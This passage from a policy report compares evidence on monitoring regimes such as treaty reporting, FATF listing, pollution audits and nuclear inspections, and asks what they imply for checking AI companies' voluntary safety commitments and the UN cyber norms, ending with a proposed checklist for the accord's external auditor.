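Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied the reports that governments submit under the UN treaty against torture. A committee of experts questions each government about its report, and human rights groups can submit their own accounts. Creamer and Simmons found that this process was associated with less torture. They also found evidence that it prompted press coverage and debate in national parliaments, which suggests that much of the pressure on governments came from inside their own countries.

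Only states that have joined the treaty have to report, so comparing members that report with members that do not separates the effect of reporting from the effect of joining. The comparison does not rule out that governments report more diligently when they are already improving. Estimates of torture are also uncertain, because researchers mostly learn about it from human rights reports, which may become more complete as outside attention grows.

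The torture treaty is binding, and its process goes well beyond self-reporting. The UN's survey on the cyber norms is voluntary, with no committee, no competing accounts from others and no routine publication. The torture findings are therefore little evidence that the survey changes conduct.

Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the yearly reports in which the US State Department grades other governments on their efforts against human trafficking. Because countries entered the reports in different years, the researchers could examine whether a country became more likely to pass a law against trafficking once it was included. They found that it did, and that countries on the US watch list were also more likely to pass one. They attributed this to social pressure, but the United States can withhold some kinds of aid from governments with the lowest grade, so fear of losing aid may explain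 part of the effect.

Julia Morse found that countries on the Financial Action Task Force's public list adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than other countries. She attributed this largely to banks and investors, which may charge listed countries more or avoid them. Selection bias is a serious problem because the task force lists countries for having weak rules, and those countries have more laws left to pass. A fair comparison needs unlisted countries with similar gaps. Morse looked at variation between countries and over time, which helps, but researchers cannot assign countries to the list at random.

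The trafficking and terrorist financing studies both measure whether governments passed laws. Passing a law is a real change, but countries with good laws can still have poor results. The studies are therefore better evidence that ratings lead to legislation than that ratings reduce trafficking or terrorism.

### What the experiments add

Random assignment removes self-selection because chance decides who is monitored. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan used random assignment in a two-year trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there already required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

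Plants in the comparison group chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants in the comparison group exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

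The trial introduced the random assignment of auditors, the central fund, the repeat measurements and the bonus together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The audits were also mandatory. A Gujarati factory could not refuse its audit, and the state's pollution regulator could close it down, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary audit scheme.

The finding about auditors should apply to AI better than the finding about pollution, because auditors chosen by their clients have the same reason to be lenient in both industries. Truthful reports changed the factories' conduct, presumably because the regulator could act on them, but the White House Accord has no such regulator. An AI auditor's work would also be harder to check. A second team can take another sample from a chimney, but two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a company's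 monitoring of its models is adequate.

More inspections do not always help much, either. In a separate trial, Duflo and her colleagues worked with the same regulator to double the rate of inspections at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better. Inspectors had been better at finding extreme polluters when they chose which plants to visit. In the model above, extra inspections do little if they barely raise the chance of exposing the worst offenders.

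Researchers can also test whether criticism affects public opinion, although this is a less direct measure of conduct. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz ran survey experiments with national samples of Americans about the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies heavily on social pressure. People who read that foreign countries had criticised the United States became more supportive of compliance.

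Respondents were randomly assigned to read the criticism, so the criticism did cause the change in opinion. But the study measured their answers to questions, not how people vote or what governments do. The result is also less relevant to secret cyber operations, which citizens may never hear about, and to companies whose customers care more about price than safety.

### The missing studies on AI and cyber norms

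No published study appears to have measured the effect of monitoring on how well AI companies keep their voluntary promises or how well states follow the UN cyber norms. Recent research describes conduct but does not isolate its causes. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments and took no measurements from before July 2023. Pawlak's study of the EU could not separate the norms' influence from the EU's own reasons for acting.

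The number of published safety frameworks rose in 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline. The deadline may well have led some companies to publish sooner, but some companies that were not original signatories also published frameworks, and companies had new laws to prepare for in California and the EU. The available counts can't show how many companies the deadline influenced, or whether companies that published frameworks then ran their models more safely.

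Outside scrutiny has not always prevented retreats from voluntary commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development, even though several groups were already examining or grading its safety practices. The scrutiny may still have had some effect, since the company might have retreated further without it.

It is also hard to tell whether the September 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking changed conduct. The security company FireEye reported a marked fall in intrusions by groups based in China, but it traced the start of the fall to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. US criminal charges against Chinese officers, a reorganisation of China's armed forces, and a switch to methods that were harder to detect could all have contributed.

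Studies like those of Responsible Care would be hard to do in either field. The six companies in the White House Accord all joined on the same day, so researchers cannot compare early members with late ones, and few similar companies remain outside the accord. Most cyber operations are secret, and all UN members have accepted the same eleven norms, so no member state is left as a comparison. The chemical studies were possible because a federal law had required factories, whether or not their owners were members, to report toxic emissions since 1987, two years before the voluntary code began.

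## Which features carry over between domains

A monitoring feature that works in one field may fail in another because it depends on a condition that the second field doesn't meet. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), for example, can rate a country's results partly because other governments report how well that country cooperated with their investigations. When an AI company tests an unreleased model on its own premises, usually nobody else has a record of what happened.

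The table lists seven features of monitoring schemes and the main condition each needs. It also shows whether the UN cyber norms and AI companies' promises meet that condition, and why.

| Feature | Condition it needs | UN cyber norms | AI companies' promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific indicators | Outsiders can observe the conduct | Partly: laws and response teams are visible, but restraint is not | Partly: published documents are visible, but internal tests and decisions are not |
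| Fixed reporting cycle | The promise and the thing assessed change more slowly than the cycle | Yes: the norms have kept their wording since 2015 | Partly: a procedure may last for years, but models and policies change within months |
| Publication by default | Most of the facts are safe to release | Partly: domestic measures are safe to publish, but operations may stay secret for decades | Mostly: dates and auditors' names reveal little, and many trade secrets lose their value quickly |
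| An assessor the subject does not choose | Somebody else can appoint the assessor and secure access | No: no UN body has this power | Partly: the European Commission has it under EU law, but each company hires its own auditor under the White House Accord |
| Separate ratings for paper and results | More than one party holds evidence of results | Partly: both states have a record of a request for help, but only the attacker has its own orders | Partly: victims and evaluators have some records, but the company has most of them |
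| Help for weak performers | Lack of capacity causes the failure | Yes, for norms that ask for action: many states lack staff and equipment | Rarely: the largest developers can pay for what they need |
| Graded response to failure | A body can withhold something that participants value | No: the norms give no body that power | Partly: regulators can impose fines where a law applies, but the accord offers little that anyone could withdraw |

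### Observable conduct and stable promises

Specific indicators need a shared standard as well as conduct that outsiders can observe. Several AI companies have promised to watermark AI-generated content, but *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that many watermarking systems are specific to one firm and incompatible with others. Two companies could both truthfully report that they use watermarks even though neither company's software can detect the other's.

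Precise wording also has a drawback. The Internet Governance Forum's *Exploring Best Practices in relation to International Cybersecurity Agreements* (2020), which looks to other fields for lessons on cyber norms, lists overly strict wording among the common reasons that norms fail. Looser norms can attract parties with different aims and survive a change in circumstances. But the study also attributes the success of nuclear norms to their concreteness.

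One way to reconcile these findings is to keep the norm general and put the detail in a checklist that states can revise. Digital Watch reports that some participants in the UN talks suggested treating the Chair's checklist as a living document. Monitors would then need to keep some questions unchanged so that they could compare a state's answers over time.

A fixed cycle suits the cyber norms well because a monitor could ask about the same eleven norms in 2027 and 2031. It suits AI companies less well because a developer may replace its best model during an assessment. A FATF assessment takes about 14 months from the government's first submission to the meeting that discusses the report, so the findings could describe a product that few people still use.

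AI monitoring could use two schedules, with a yearly report on lasting procedures, such as how staff respond to alarms, and a shorter report with each major release. The commitments would also have to remain unchanged long enough to be assessed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI developers revise their commitments unilaterally.

### Secrecy and the choice of assessor

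States and companies both keep secrets, but often for different reasons. A government may hide a cyber operation to protect an informant or a way into a foreign network, and the need for secrecy can last for decades. Much of what companies withhold is commercially sensitive, such as a training method that may be common knowledge in two years. Delayed publication would therefore work better for many company secrets than for intelligence operations.

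Publication by default would make each party justify what it leaves out. In the UN survey, a government's answers stay private unless it submits them for publication. Changing that default would produce more information about laws and institutions, but little about military or intelligence operations. For AI companies, a common publication date could also ease the worry that disclosing first would help competitors.

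The number of participants affects who can act as assessor. The UN has 193 members, so a peer review of cyber norms could usually draw experts from countries that have no dispute with the state under review. Reviewing every member over six years would mean about 32 reviews a year, which is feasible but expensive. The six companies in the White House Accord compete with one another, so a reviewer from any of them would have a stake in the result. Outside evaluators suit companies better, and six companies are few enough to assess every year.

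Digital Watch's *Best practice forum on cybersecurity* reports that participants at an Internet Governance Forum session proposed peer review for cyber norms as a way to share experience and good practice. States might accept this more readily than FATF's ratings, but without ratings, readers would have to judge each state's conduct themselves.

To be independent, an auditor also needs some control over which risks are assessed and what counts as passing. If the company can decide both, even an auditor it did not choose may only confirm that the company met its own low standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates voluntary AI commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions.

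### Evidence of results, help and penalties

FATF's separate ratings for laws and results would suit some cyber norms. Suppose a country publishes a good procedure for handling requests for help under norm h but answers only three of the ten it receives. The governments that asked would know whether they got an answer, so a monitor could rate the country high on procedure and low on results without seeing secret files. The method fails for norm f, on damaging infrastructure, because the victims may not know who attacked them.

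When a government tests an AI model, it can gather its own evidence about the model, so the developer is not the only one that has any. An earlier draft of the US order of June 2026 would have given the government 90 days of access before release instead of 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials would have had more time to find problems the developer had missed. But the public could use the government's evidence to rate a company only if the government released some of it.

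Help with compliance is one of the easiest features to transfer to the cyber norms, because many states want to follow the norms but lack the means. Digital Watch reports that in the UN talks, Kenya and Mauritius stressed capacity-building, and Kenya described the technical difficulty of implementing certain norms. Tonga raised the particular needs of small island states. Help would do much less to stop a capable state that chooses to attack.

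Large AI companies seldom fail to meet their commitments for lack of money, though smaller developers may lack expertise. According to Wang and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Such guidance can help a company that doesn't know how to test for a risk, but it doesn't address the pressure on a company that skips the test because a rival is about to release a model.

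Penalties are harder to transfer. The Internet Governance Forum study explains the strength of diplomatic immunity partly by reciprocity, since a state that mistreats foreign diplomats puts its own diplomats abroad at risk. Cyber norms have no equally safe form of reciprocity. A government that responded to an attack on its power grid by damaging the attacker's grid could harm civilians and might break norm f itself. It would also have to be sure who the attacker was. Sanctions avoid some of these dangers, but each government decides for itself whether to impose them.

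### Arms control as a model for AI

Proposals to monitor AI often borrow from nuclear controls. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that software is intangible, that AI advances faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies do most of the development. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima gave them a common reference point for the danger of nuclear weapons.

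Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because studying nuclear controls may show what would not work for AI. For example, in 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Other countries could be just as suspicious of an AI inspectorate designed by the country with the leading AI companies.

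*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The new agency would set safety standards, monitor companies and their data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI. Its easiest monitoring task would be to check whether companies had published the documents they promised. Later it could monitor computing remotely and send inspectors to data centres.

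Belfield answers three common criticisms of this idea:

- Critics argue that countries do not agree on the danger. Belfield replies that many governments already see a possible threat to national security, and that testing models will produce better evidence about it.
- Critics argue that inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium. Belfield replies that training the most capable models takes huge, visible and expensive facilities, so an agency could concentrate on five to ten companies.
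- Critics argue that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for violations.

The reply about hardware is convincing when the promise is not to train very large models in secret. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item covered by the main nuclear export controls. But most of the promises AI companies have made since 2023 concern how they test, protect and describe their models, and counting chips cannot show, for example, whether staff ignored an alarm. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will keep requiring more and more computing power, and accepts that the proposals would be much less appealing if it did not.

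Inspectors in these regimes also have legal rights that voluntary schemes don't give them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents for AI, and describes them as "hard law" with technical inspections. A nuclear inspector can insist on visiting a declared plant because the state has accepted a legal duty to allow it. If AI companies adopted inspections without a legal duty to allow them, each company could refuse an inspection it expected to go badly.

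Belfield's proposal gives companies and countries a strong incentive to accept inspections, since governments could deny advanced chips to those that stayed outside the system. Denying chips would be a plausible penalty for a secret training run but far too harsh for a late report, so the agency would also need smaller penalties. The scheme would also no longer be voluntary in any ordinary sense, because companies would have to join to get the chips they need.

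### Finance as a model for AI

FATF is a natural precedent for AI governance because it works without a treaty of its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a suggestion to adopt FATF's system of common standards and peer review. The limitation it identifies is that financial regulators can rely on banks to check transactions, while a company that runs AI on its own computers needs no intermediary.

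This objection is weaker for companies that run models for other people. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes financial monitoring as the closest of three precedents for governing how people use trained models. The other two are monitoring medicines after they go on sale and reporting aviation safety problems. Like a bank, an AI provider could check who its customers are and report suspicious activity.

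If an AI provider turns a customer away, the customer might still download another model and run it privately. *Beyond Training* argues that the financial system has coped with similar evasion, such as informal money transfers and cryptocurrency, only because countries coordinate and evaluate one another. AI providers would need comparable coordination, or customers could move to the least careful provider.

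Belfield describes another proposal for an International AI Organisation, modelled on FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. This organisation would certify countries, whereas the agency Belfield proposes would monitor companies and facilities. Certifying countries would make peer review easier, because governments could assess how well other governments supervise their AI companies. But it would be a poor way to monitor the White House Accord, because the US government has not taken on a duty to supervise how companies carry it out.

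### What cyber norms could borrow, and what AI already has

The Internet Governance Forum study compares international norms by how specific they are, how widely parties accept them, whether legal documents contain them, and how serious the consequences of a violation are. By its account, nuclear and diplomatic norms do well on all four. The UN cyber norms have wide formal acceptance, but no treaty contains them as a set, and breaking one often has few consequences.

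The study also covers the Global Sullivan Principles of 1999, a voluntary corporate code that promoted human rights and social justice. Companies that signed had to submit reports, but the principles gave no measure of success and set almost no penalty for breaking them. The study finds that the principles met only one of its four conditions. It also credits them with helping to inspire broader codes of business ethics, so weak promises may lead to stronger ones later.

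These comparisons suggest which features may help a norm succeed, but they don't prove it. The Forum's researchers chose cases that were effective, so they could not check whether unsuccessful norms had the same features. Their two best examples are also based on binding treaties.

The practice of rewarding outsiders who report flaws has already carried over from cybersecurity to AI. Companies promised it in the 2023 White House commitments, but adoption was uneven. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 signatories an average score of 34% on this commitment, and eight scored zero.

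The comparison with software flaws also has limits. A software maker can often fix a flaw with a single update, but a harmful answer that a developer has trained a model to avoid may reappear when a user rewords the request. Counting fixed reports could therefore exaggerate an AI company's progress.

### Scoring states like companies

Company scorecards could also serve as a model for monitoring states. The organisation Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite research on its 2018 index that drew partly on interviews with company representatives and civil society groups. This research found the results clear and newsworthy enough to help campaigners. A public table of states' scores on the cyber norms might help campaigners in a similar way.

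The workload would be a problem. Scoring all 193 UN members on 30 indicators, the number Wang and colleagues used for companies, would take 5,790 judgements. If two scorers disagreed as often as the scorers in that study, they would have to settle about 1,400 disputes. They would also need to read laws and policies in dozens of languages.

The choice of what to measure in such a table would matter even more. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, scores countries in its Global Cybersecurity Index on areas such as laws, technical institutions and training. In the 2020 edition, the United States came first and Russia shared fifth place. Russia could rank that high despite the US charges over attacks on Ukraine's power grid because the index does not measure restraint. A scorecard for the UN norms would have to report conduct under norms f and k separately, and mark it "unknown"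 where nobody has good evidence.

### Five checks on the accord's external auditor

A checklist like the one ASEAN wrote for the cyber norms could make the White House Accord easier to monitor. The five items below turn the accord's promise of an external auditor into questions about evidence.

| Checklist item | Evidence that would show it | Could outsiders check it by February 2027? |
|---|---|---|
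| The company hired an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | A dated announcement that names the auditor, with confirmation from the auditor | Yes, if either of them makes the appointment public |
| The auditor has no serious conflict of interest | A signed statement of fees, shareholdings and other business with the company | Partly: announced partnerships are visible, but private contracts are not |
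| The auditor can examine the models, records and staff it needs | Published terms of access and a list of refused requests | Partly: only where the company or auditor publishes the terms |
| The auditor tested whether the controls work | The dates, methods and results of tests, including staged violations | Probably not: the auditor will have had little time, and nobody has promised to publish the results |
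| The board committee received the findings and made sure that staff fixed the problems | Dated minutes and a repeat test after each repair | No, unless the company chooses to release them |

The appointment is the easiest item to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have already named outside evaluators, but each would still have to say which evaluator fills the role in the accord. An outsider could write to all six companies in January and publish their replies. If a company did not answer, the accurate entry would be "not shown", because the companies never promised to name their auditors.

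Outsiders can find some possible conflicts of interest by searching company announcements, which show, for example, Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic. On access, Transluce's published terms with OpenAI show that an evaluator can disclose the main limits on its work without revealing the company's secrets. Without such terms, an outsider could not tell whether the auditor had read internal logs or only interviewed a manager.

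Lack of time is the main obstacle to checking the tests. If a company finished its minimum standards on the deadline of 31 January 2027, its auditor would have at most four weeks to test the controls against them before the end of February. An earlier test could be useful, but it would measure the controls against some other standard. Evidence that staff had fixed a problem and tested the repair would probably come even later.

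Suppose one company names its auditor, publishes the terms of access and lists its other business with the auditor, while a second company says only that it complied with the accord. In February, a scorer could mark the first company's appointment and terms as "shown" and its conflict disclosure as "partly checked". All five items would remain "not shown" for the second company. These scores would be good evidence that the first company is more open, but they would not show whose controls work better.

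When the signatories meet to set common standards, they could agree to publish one page each year listing the auditor's name, the auditor's other business with the company, the terms of access and the test dates. These details would be of little use to attackers and competitors. The Super Intelligence Force could also request this information from all six companies and publish it in one place.
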